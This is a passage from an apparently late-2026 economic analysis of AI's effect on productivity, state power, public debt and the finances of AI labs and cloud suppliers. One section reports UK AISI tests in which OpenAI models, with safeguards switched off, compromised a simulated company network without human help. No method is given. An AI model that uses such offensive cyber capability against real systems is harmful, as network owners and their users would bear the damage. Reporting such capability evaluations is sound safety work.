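| Most private-sector economists, per BMO Economics | 0.1–0.3 points | Labour productivity | Varies between forecasters |
| OECD | 0.2–0.6 points | Productivity | People use AI more widely and intensively than now |
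| Filippucci and colleagues | Up to 0.9 points | TFP | Large gains in knowledge work, little drag from other industries |
| Hatzius | About 1.5 points | Labour productivity | A full transition within ten years |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | About 1.8 points | Productivity | AI pays on every exposed task and keeps improving |
| Anthropic, modest | About 0.4 points | GDP | Limited capability and use |
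| Anthropic, substantial | About 2 points | GDP | More capable AI in wider use |
| Anthropic, extreme | About 7.4 points | GDP | Very capable AI in very wide use |

These rows measure slightly different things, since new equipment can raise GDP and labour productivity without raising TFP. But that difference is much too small to explain the gap between Acemoglu's and Hatzius's estimates, which comes mainly from the share of work each expects AI to reach within ten years.

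How quickly AI could offset a shock depends heavily on which forecast is right. Making up a lasting loss of 1 percent of output would take about 18 years at Acemoglu's rate, a little over a year at 0.9 points a year, and eight months at Hatzius's rate.

### What the official statistics can tell

If AI were already adding a percentage point or more to annual productivity growth, the gain should show up in the national figures. US productivity has been growing faster than in the 2010s. Labour productivity grew 2.2 percent in 2025 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, which excludes farms and government. The agency's TFP series is less encouraging.

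| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| TFP growth | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

TFP growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), while AI was spreading quickly. The 2025 figure is preliminary.

Only quarterly figures for labour productivity are available for 2026, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expresses them as annual rates. In June the bureau lowered first-quarter growth from its first estimate of 0.8 percent to 0.3 percent, Quartz (2026) reported. Second-quarter growth was 1.4 percent, according to Newsroom America. The bureau estimated third-quarter growth at 3.6 percent in November, and its revised *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, raised the figure to 4.9 percent. Productivity was up 2.4 percent from a year earlier.

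Labour productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. The recent pace is close to the average since 1947, which is 2.2 percent.

AI's contribution to productivity growth is hard to detect because estimates of that growth are revised so much. Based on the survey of time savings, the extra hours AI saved over the latest year could have raised labour productivity by about half a percentage point, if workers used them all productively. The revision between November and December changed the estimate of yearly growth from 2.1 to 2.4 percent, a difference more than half as large as AI's possible contribution.

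The business cycle is a bigger complication. When demand is strong, firms use their staff and machines more intensively, so output per hour rises even without new technology, then falls back when demand weakens. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, a San Francisco Fed publication, tried to separate these effects. Output per hour in US business grew 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. Extra capital and more intensive use of existing resources accounted for 1.3 points of that, nearly double their contribution from 2005 to 2022. TFP accounted for only 0.7 points, compared with 0.5 in the earlier period and 2 in the boom of 1996 to 2004. Li's TFP growth is lower than the official figures for 2023 and 2024 partly because it excludes the effect of more intensive use. Some of the extra capital is AI equipment, so AI investment may be raising labour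 productivity, but that effect will fade if the investment does.

The timing also suggests that AI did not cause most of the recent pickup in productivity growth. University of Chicago economist Syverson (2026) dates the pickup to mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release and while AI investment was still small. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates after the pandemic, which may have moved workers into more productive jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far.

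Comparing industries avoids part of the timing problem. If AI is responsible, productivity should have sped up most in the industries that use it most. Syverson compared each industry's AI adoption with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth and found a positive relationship, but one weak enough to be due to chance. Retail weakened the relationship because shops became much more productive with little AI. Without retail it is more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns that dropping an awkward case is risky. Li found that, of the four industries with the highest adoption, professional services contributed more to growth than before the pandemic, but information, finance and education did not. Yet the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, shows productivity in the information industry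 growing much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. An industry's contribution also depends on how many hours people work in it, so a small industry can improve quickly without changing the national total much.

Government statisticians cannot directly measure AI's effect on productivity because the US national accounts have no line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. Their main model shows AI raising productivity, but the estimates depend on how they set it up.

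Economists reading the same data differ mostly in how much weight they give weak signals. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision, and concluded that AI's gains were starting to appear in national figures. In November, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) described a small increase in what the economy can supply, visible "if you squint", and a much larger effect on demand.

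### Why the gains may come late

Syverson explains why a technology can be valuable for years before its value appears in the statistics. Suppose an insurer's 100 staff handle 1,000 claims a day. The firm buys AI and takes five people off claims for a year to redesign procedures and train their colleagues. The other 95 handle 950 claims a day, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent. The five are building something valuable, but accountants record their pay as a cost and count no output for it. If they were putting up an office building, statisticians would count it as investment.

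Later, the new procedures let the 100 staff handle 1,200 claims. The statistics then overstate the productivity gain, because they don't count the redesign as an input and so attribute its whole effect to productivity. The early understatement and later overstatement form the J-curve. In work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, Syverson found that with earlier technologies the period of understatement could last well over a decade.

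Factories had a similar delay when they switched from steam to electricity. Many owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and left the rest of the building as it was. Larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. Using AI to draft emails inside an unchanged approval process looks like the first stage. The writer Dror Poleg reports that about four in ten employed Americans used generative AI for work in a given week by the second quarter of 2026, but the St. Louis Fed's findings suggest that few use it for most of their tasks.

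The J-curve is a convenient argument, though, because weak figures fit it whether or not the technology eventually pays off. Falling profits at banks that adopt AI could be an early dip, but a bad investment would look the same at this stage. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* makes a more specific comparison with the early 1990s, when labour productivity also picked up before TFP and the boom became clear only later. In May 2026, the Fed's economists found no strong evidence of a new boom, but they saw the resemblance as grounds for cautious optimism.

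Firms may get through the dip faster this time because they can rent the technology. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). In a summary for the Japanese institute RIETI, they explain that most firms that use AI rent it from suppliers instead of building their own systems. An accounting firm can subscribe in an afternoon, without having to rebuild as factory owners once did. Firms still need time to retrain staff and reassign tasks.

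### Why forecasters underestimated AI itself

Forecasters have mostly underestimated the technology, and this error carries over into economic estimates. An experiment takes a year or more to run and publish, and economists then use the result to predict the next ten years. Acemoglu's 27 percent saving on labour came from workers using some of the first chatbots. The later experiment, which pooled models released over the following years, found a 45 percent saving in time. Its participants had no access to AI that could use tools or carry out a task from start to finish, which many people now use.

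Falling costs make fixed assumptions go out of date even faster. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a task that is too expensive to automate today would need only about a tenth of the computing in just over two years. A forecaster who decides once which tasks are profitable to automate, and keeps that list for a decade, will miss most of that change. Models are also becoming more capable. Carollo and colleagues point to the growing length of software tasks that AI can complete, and to what they call the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move.

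These errors don't imply equally large errors about productivity, because a forecaster can be far too cautious about what models will do and still be right that a hospital will take eight years to reorganise around them. But they are a reason to be suspicious of the lowest estimates of productivity gains. The Federal Reserve Board economists who find little effect on productivity so far still think large and lasting effects are likely.

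## Can AI be powerful in war and science without solving economic problems?

AI models have improved much faster than national productivity figures, and many economists expect the gap to last for years. If they are right, a country could lead the world in AI, gain an advantage in war and science from it, and still struggle with dear fuel, scarce housing and heavy debt. The argument has three premises:

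1. AI is strongest where the work is digital and someone can check the result quickly, as in code, mathematics and cyber operations.
2. A single state can turn that ability into power even if few of its firms and citizens use AI.
3. Economic shocks bite on oil, shipping, housing, debt and demand, and better software does not directly supply any of these.

There is strong evidence that AI excels at digital work that can be checked. The claims about state power and physical scarcity are more plausible over a few years than over several decades.

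### Work that a computer can check

A model that is usually wrong can still be useful if its answers can be checked quickly. Suppose a model finds a correct proof only once in a hundred independent attempts. If software can check each attempt in seconds, the model has a 95 percent chance of success within 300 tries, and nobody has to read the failures. If a person must spend two hours checking each attempt, 300 tries take 600 hours. A port authority deciding where to dredge cannot make 300 tries, and it may wait years to learn whether it chose well.

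*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends this point to the whole economy, arguing that growth is limited by the cost of having people verify the work rather than the cost of automating it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do.) Acemoglu forecasts low productivity gains from AI for a similar reason. Models have little to learn from in tasks that depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success.

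Mathematics is an obvious case of checkable work. In late 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones gave an OpenAI model a growth theory problem that takes him an hour or two at a whiteboard (*AI and Economic Growth*, 2025). The model solved it in five minutes, although it made mistakes on later problems. By 2026 AI had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. This has not reduced the fuel that shipping companies burn, because engineers could already simulate water flowing around a hull. The open question was whether the equations always have well-behaved solutions.

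Success is easy to recognise in cyber operations too, because an attacker either gets into a network or doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. A model had first beaten AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

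*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. The test therefore measures the models' capabilities, which exceed what a criminal could get from the public versions or achieve against a bank whose staff are watching.

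### From ability to power

A government can afford $168, and it can put a small team to work with a model without waiting for most of the country's businesses and hospitals to reorganise around AI. In Britain, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre has been testing advanced models in the state's cyber defence, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The US Defense Department has used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage since 2017, under Project Maven. In February 2024, US Central Command used such software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

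Power also differs from prosperity because breaking things is easier than making them work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links, the parts of a process that AI cannot improve, slow AI's benefits but may speed up its harms. A shipping line needs fuel, a crew, an open port and working software to deliver a container. Better software improves only one of these, but an attacker who disables the software can stop the voyage. Iran demonstrated the same principle without needing AI in 2026, when it disrupted the world's oil trade by closing a single strait.

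The ability to disrupt is a limited kind of power. A state that can shut down a rival's port still needs shells, fuel and soldiers to hold territory, and the rival can use similar AI models to find and repair its own weaknesses. An air force that uses Project Maven to help choose targets still needs its own aircraft.

### When half of a job becomes free

Suppose a freight firm spends $2,000 to move a container. Half goes on planning, customs forms and customer service, and half on fuel, crew and port fees. If AI makes the office work free, the cost falls to $1,000. A model a thousand times better would not lower it further, because the office work would already be free.

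Now suppose fuel makes up $600 of the cost and its price doubles. If AI made office work free, the savings would more than cover the increase. But if AI cuts office costs by a quarter, it saves $250, and moving the container costs $2,350.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same idea to a whole economy. In their model every task is essential, so even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. If a share *s* of the economy's tasks, measured by cost, becomes free and unlimited while the amount of every other task stays the same, their equations imply:

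output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is close to zero, extra planning is no use without extra trucks. The model assumes σ is below one.

| Share of the economy that becomes free | Gain in output if σ = 0.2 | Gain in output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
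| 30% | 9% | 43% |
| 50% | 19% | 100% |
| 90% | 78% | 900% |

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, and Jones told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that infinite software would make the country just 2 percent richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI* (2026) summarises another of his illustrations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. The software figure matches an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, and the cognitive-labour figure matches a σ of 0.2. The choice of σ hardly matters for software, but automating half the economy raises output by a fifth if σ is 0.2 and doubles it if σ is 0.5.

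The formula also leaves out people changing jobs. If AI does the work of a customs clerk and the clerk retrains as an electrician, the economy gets more electrical work, which was scarce. Retraining takes years, so the table is more reliable for the period just after a shock than for the long run.

History gives the theory some support. Desktop computers now have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but US income per person has kept growing at roughly 2 percent a year, as it has for 150 years. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never automated another task, they would have lost 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. The exact percentage is uncertain because the economists used an AI research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each year.

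### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union shows that a country can be a military and scientific power for decades without becoming prosperous. It launched the first satellite in 1957, put the first person into orbit in 1961 and by the 1970s had a nuclear arsenal to match that of the United States. Its mathematicians were among the best in the world. Yet families waited years for a flat or a car, and from the early 1970s the country relied on large grain imports, which oil exports helped to pay for. When oil prices collapsed in 1986, its military and scientific strength could not make up the lost income, and the state broke up five years later.

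The Soviet economy struggled partly because the military used up resources that the rest of it needed. Western estimates for the 1980s put Soviet military spending at around 15 percent of output or more, against about 6 percent in the United States. The defence industry got first choice of good engineers and materials, and secrecy kept many of its inventions out of civilian factories.

But Soviet central planning also gave factory managers little reason to adopt new technology, a problem the United States doesn't have. And AI is easier to share than a rocket, because a bakery with no use for a missile guidance system can rent the same model that a government uses to probe a network. The Soviet case shows that a state can excel at a few technical goals while its people face shortages, but it is weak evidence that AI will produce the same result in a market economy.

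GDP can obscure the difference between building military power and solving economic problems, because it counts weapons as output. Naudé (2024) notes in *What They Don’t Teach You about Artificial Intelligence at Business School* that producing military goods raised US GDP by 72 percent between 1940 and 1945. Meat and petrol were rationed during the war, even as GDP grew.

### Does power need a wide base?

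According to Wellisz (2024) in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that nations rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, across many industries than by dominating a few leading ones. On this view, inventing the best AI model is not enough to keep a country strong if few of its firms use it.

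Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that a general-purpose technology changes warfare in many small ways over several decades, and that it favours militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Electricity gradually gave navies wireless telegraphy, searchlights, submarine engines and better-aimed guns. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but it had too few electrical firms and engineers to build on this as Britain did. Russian electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

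This counts heavily against the claim that a state can turn AI into power without wide adoption, though less so for cyber operations, where a small team can rent what it needs. But armies and intelligence agencies get their best models from civilian companies that must keep finding customers or investors. If those companies fail commercially, the military advantage is at risk too, although a government might support them on security grounds.

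Ding's theory is about changes that take decades, but wars can start and end much sooner. In *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Daniel Drezner called it "an apolitical theory" of how one great power overtakes another. A government that expects to fall behind slowly may use a temporary lead in cyber operations while it lasts.

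The United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI models and to spread AI at home and abroad. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa treats these as separate races and thinks China may be less far ahead in adoption than many people assume.

### Public debt

AI's supporters make some of their largest claims about government debt. Bessent told a Group of 20 meeting that the only way out of debt was to grow, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?*. Elon Musk calls AI the only way to fix the US debt of about $40 trillion, Pringle (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way*.

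Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that forecasts how policy affects the federal budget, disagrees. In *AI Won’t Stave Off the Debt Disaster* (Daniels, 2026), he says that AI is not "a magic bullet" and that the question is "not even close". His group estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent over ten years and reduce deficits by about $400 billion in total, or 1 percent of the debt.

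A government's debt stops growing relative to the economy when:

GDP growth, including inflation = yearly deficit ÷ total debt

The United States owes the public roughly as much as its annual GDP and has recently borrowed about 6 percent of GDP a year, so GDP has to grow by about 6 percent a year to keep the debt stable relative to GDP. With 2 percent inflation, that requires real growth of about 4 percent, twice the usual rate. Faster growth also raises tax revenue and shrinks the deficit, which is a reason to expect the true figure to be lower. Daniels thinks real growth of 3 percent might just stabilise the debt, while Wolfers (2026), in *Could the AI Boom Solve America's Debt Problem?*, puts the requirement at roughly 6 percent after inflation.

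Fortune (2026) reported a Yale Budget Lab estimate that productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year could eventually reduce the debt relative to GDP, but only if the government spends nothing to support workers AI displaces. US productivity grew almost that fast in the year to the third quarter of 2026, although AI probably contributed little. Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?* gives the same researchers' estimate that the gain in tax revenue by 2030 could be about half as large if AI moves income from wages to capital, which the government taxes more lightly.

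Smetters's conclusion depends on his modest forecast. If real growth were 4.1 percent, as in Anthropic's "substantial" scenario, the debt would probably stop growing relative to GDP. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble and Government Debt*, argues that anyone who expects AI to transform the economy soon should therefore stop worrying about debt. He has a point that the two views are inconsistent, but a Treasury cannot rely on a forecast that may be wrong. Pringle reported that a Brookings study found a gap even in its most optimistic AI scenario.

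Debt also makes a state's power depend on its prosperity. Wolfers notes that the US government now spends more on interest than on defence. A state with a weak budget can pay for advanced AI for years, but interest payments leave less money for everything else, including the armed forces.

### AI that invents its way around the limits

AI might supply oil, housing and transport indirectly by speeding up science, in which case the premise about physical scarcity is wrong in the long run. Jones described how this could happen in his 2025 talk. AI automates most coding, then helps design better algorithms, chips and robots, and robots controlled by very capable AI take over physical work. He said that each step might fail but none is out of the question. Conversable Economist adds that better health and clean energy could matter more to people than anything AI does to GDP.

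*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several models of AI-led research and finds that, across them, hard-to-improve steps limit the whole process. An AI system may propose a thousand battery materials overnight, but a laboratory still has to make and test them, and a factory has to produce the best one. Self-driving cars completed a desert race run by the US military's research agency in 2005, yet more than 20 years later people still do nearly all the driving. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, human labour remains necessary however much computing there is. The paper assumes that such a task exists, which may stop being true if robots become good enough.

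AI-led science therefore weakens the argument that AI's power will never bring prosperity. It is less help to a country facing an oil shock this year, because even a successful discovery must go through laboratories, factories and building sites before it replaces any oil.

### Software as an industry

Another reply is that AI can do much to make people richer without supplying oil, because digital work is already a large part of the economy. Baker puts US software spending at an annual rate of $960 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 3 to 4 percent of GDP and up to twice the share Jones used.

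Office work makes up much more of the economy than software does. Smetters said in Concord Coalition's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI could replace up to three-quarters of the work in highly exposed occupations such as office administration and financial operations, and that about 40 percent of the economy is exposed. That is roughly 30 percent of the economy's work. If AI did it perfectly and at no cost, the formula above would give a gain of 9 to 43 percent, while his own group expects 1.5 percent within a decade. Firms take time to adopt AI, and AI usually makes a task cheaper rather than free.

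Software and office work could produce a productivity gain large enough to outweigh many shocks if it came quickly. But a family that pays less for accounting software still pays full price for petrol, and the gain cannot raise spending if the people who lose office jobs spend less.

### A record of underestimating AI

Sceptics have often been wrong about what AI could do. Naudé wrote in 2024 that AI firms were turning to the military because the civilian economy was stagnating and energy was limiting AI's growth. In the same paper he quoted a remark that the smartest AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. AISI has also had to revise its forecasts. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and by May newer models had beaten that, according to Help Net Security's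 *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said he had expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer".

This record is a good reason to doubt any fixed list of things AI cannot do, and to doubt that AI will stay strong mainly where checking is quick. But AISI's errors were about digital, checkable tasks, where AI should do best according to the argument, so they are little evidence of how soon robots will lay pipes or how fast a hospital will reorganise.

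Economists and AI optimists disagree mostly about those bottlenecks (Coey 2026, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*). If AI follows the pattern of past automation, Jones and Tonetti find that US growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in their quickest scenario. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor 2026) forecasts at least 30 percent by then, on the view that automation will come sooner. Even that forecast is for 2040, and Daniels says the trust funds that pay for American pensions and hospital care begin to run out of money in the early 2030s.

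## How fragile are the finances of the firms that supply AI?

Most forecasters expect AI's largest economic gains to take years, but the firms that supply the technology must pay their bills in the meantime. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia can do so because they are already very profitable. OpenAI will run out of money if investors stop funding it. Oracle and specialised operators such as CoreWeave rely on lenders and a few big customers. Anthropic roughly breaks even, but it has promised to spend about 13 times its current yearly revenue.

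### A short list of suppliers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the leading models. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about three-fifths of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025.

The spending is just as concentrated. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects capital spending figures for five American companies from their filings and forecasts.

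| Capital spending, $ billions | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

These totals include warehouses and offices as well as data centres. The 2027 column is the two economists' estimate, which no company has confirmed. Elon Musk's xAI and four specialised operators spent another $38 billion in 2025, so the big five accounted for about 91 percent of the ten firms' spending.

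High fixed costs favour large firms. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $50 a year (illustrative figures). A lab with 10 million customers must collect $150 from each to break even in a year, while a lab with 100 million needs only $60. The smaller lab must charge more or lose money, and it faces the same problem again when it trains the next model.

Marciniak (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a company with its own cloud can reserve scarce chips and build its model into software that people already use. A newcomer often has to rent computers from its competitors. Cheaper computing and open-weight models make it easier to sell AI products but do much less to help a newcomer pay to train a leading model.

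### Measuring fragility

A firm is financially fragile if a modest setback could leave it unable to pay what it owes. Its cash burn is the amount by which its spending exceeds the cash it takes in over a year. Its commitments are payments it has promised to make regardless of how much its customers buy. Its dependence on new funding is how much it must raise from investors or lenders to keep operating, given the cash it holds.

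A bakery that burns $50,000 a year and has $500,000 in the bank can carry on for ten years. If it has only $50,000, it has a year to find a lender. If it has also signed a long lease on a second shop, closing that shop won't save it much money.

Reported losses can be misleading because some involve no cash. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to its financing agreements.

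### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026). Its revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). But OpenAI told investors that its operating loss had also grown, to $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). That figure excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026), so the full operating loss was about $13.5 billion.

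*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet in early December. If all of that is cash or easy to sell, it would last about three years at the 2027 rate.

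In a July presentation, OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Subtracting the $45 billion for 2026 leaves $233 billion for the next four years, about $100 billion more than OpenAI has. Its burn in 2026 has already overshot, so the gap may be larger.

OpenAI has found it harder to raise money. In February 2026, its *Scaling AI for everyone* announced $110 billion from SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon. By December, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

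Anthropic's position is very different. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion and its operating loss was $567 million, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It would have made an operating profit of 15 percent of revenue without share-based pay and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though Dina puts the total above $100 billion.

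The table compares the two labs. The 2025 figures come from Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue, 2025 | $1.60 | $1.76 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $1.35 | $0.03 |
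| Spending planned or promised | About $856 billion by 2030 | $895.4 billion |

Bernstein and Cummings point out that in 2025 the labs lost more than twice as much per dollar of revenue as Uber did in 2016, and more than five times as much as Amazon did in 1999. Anthropic closed almost all of that gap in nine months, which is the best evidence so far that a lab can sell AI without losing huge sums. OpenAI's losses are shrinking relative to its revenue but still growing in dollars.

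Anthropic's weak point is its $895.4 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, which is close to a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, but Anthropic could pay it from the money it holds.

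Whether Anthropic can pay the other $825 billion depends on the schedule. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be about $83 billion a year, somewhat more than Anthropic now takes in. Over five years they would be $165 billion a year, more than twice what it takes in. Anthropic must also cover staff and other costs, so it can keep its promises only if its revenue grows a good deal more.

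OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure, but not all of that is binding. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts its commitments at $750 billion through 2030. In February the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion, although that may have covered a narrower range of costs. OpenAI's projected cash burn fell between May and July even though its planned spending rose. Stan explains that this happened because OpenAI's partners finance much of the construction. The arrangement makes OpenAI's own accounts look better, but the partners then depend on OpenAI to pay them back over time.

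### Oracle and CoreWeave

Oracle, one of those partners, made its money from database software and now builds data centres for AI labs. Its forecast investment of $65 billion in 2026 is almost as large as its revenue of $67 billion for the year to May. It could not pay for the investment out of its profits, and in February 2026 it launched a $50 billion financing programme.

Much of the return on that money depends on one customer. OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, a contract that has raised doubts about funding, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). The contract averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion in November. Oracle has some protection because certain customers pay in advance or supply their own chips, and because it has a profitable software business.

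CoreWeave borrows to buy Nvidia's chips and rents them out, mostly under long contracts to a few large customers. Microsoft provided 62 percent of its revenue in 2024. In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave made an operating profit of about $52 million but had interest costs of about $311 million, so it had to keep raising money. Long contracts give lenders some comfort because customers have to pay whether or not they use the computers, but the contracts are worth much less if a customer can't pay. When news broke on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, CoreWeave's shares fell 12 percent in a day.

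### The hyperscalers and Nvidia

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta generated roughly $550 billion of cash from their operations in their 2025 financial years and invested about $360 billion. They could therefore pay for every data centre they built and have about $190 billion left for shareholders. They forecast $690 billion of investment for 2026, and their cash from operations would have to grow by about a quarter to cover it. If it doesn't, they will have to draw on savings, borrow or give less to shareholders.

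This is a large change for companies that used to have more cash than they could spend, but it does not make them fragile. Google can pay for its AI lab, chips and data centres largely out of advertising profits, as Bernstein and Cummings note, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to support them. Hyperscalers can also stop ordering new buildings, but they have less freedom over leases they have already signed. In March 2026, Microsoft had committed $196.6 billion to leases that had not yet begun, up from $92.7 billion in June 2025.

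Nvidia is the least fragile. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, it made a net profit of $31.9 billion on revenue of $57 billion. It owns no chip factories, so its main commitments are orders for components and manufacturing capacity, which came to about $50 billion at the end of that quarter. If the hyperscalers cut their spending, Nvidia's sales and share price would fall quickly, but it could lose half its revenue and still pay its bills. Its shares fell 8 percent on 4 December, partly because of the OpenAI news and partly because of turmoil after its chief executive's Senate hearing.

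### What the equipment has to earn

The stronger firms can survive a bad investment, but their investment still has to pay off for the boom to continue. Suppose a company spends $1 trillion on equipment that lasts five years, and its investors want a return of 10 percent a year. The equal yearly income that repays them is:

yearly income = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the return and n is the number of years. With r at 0.10 and n at 5, this comes to about $264 billion. It works like a loan. After one year the company owes $1,100 billion, pays $264 billion and still owes $836 billion. That grows to $920 billion in the second year, and the company pays another $264 billion. The fifth payment clears the debt. Simply dividing the cost by five would give $200 billion a year, and the other $64 billion is the investors' return.

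How long the chips last matters at least as much as the return that investors ask for.

| Equipment lasts | Income needed at a 10% return | Income needed at a 15% return |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $315 billion | $350 billion |
| 5 years | $264 billion | $298 billion |
| 8 years | $187 billion | $223 billion |

These figures exclude running costs and cover only one year's purchases. By the fifth year, a group of firms that spends $1 trillion every year will be paying for five batches of equipment at once, which takes about $1.3 trillion a year. The five companies in the spending table expect to invest about $755 billion in 2026 and may pass $1 trillion in 2027.

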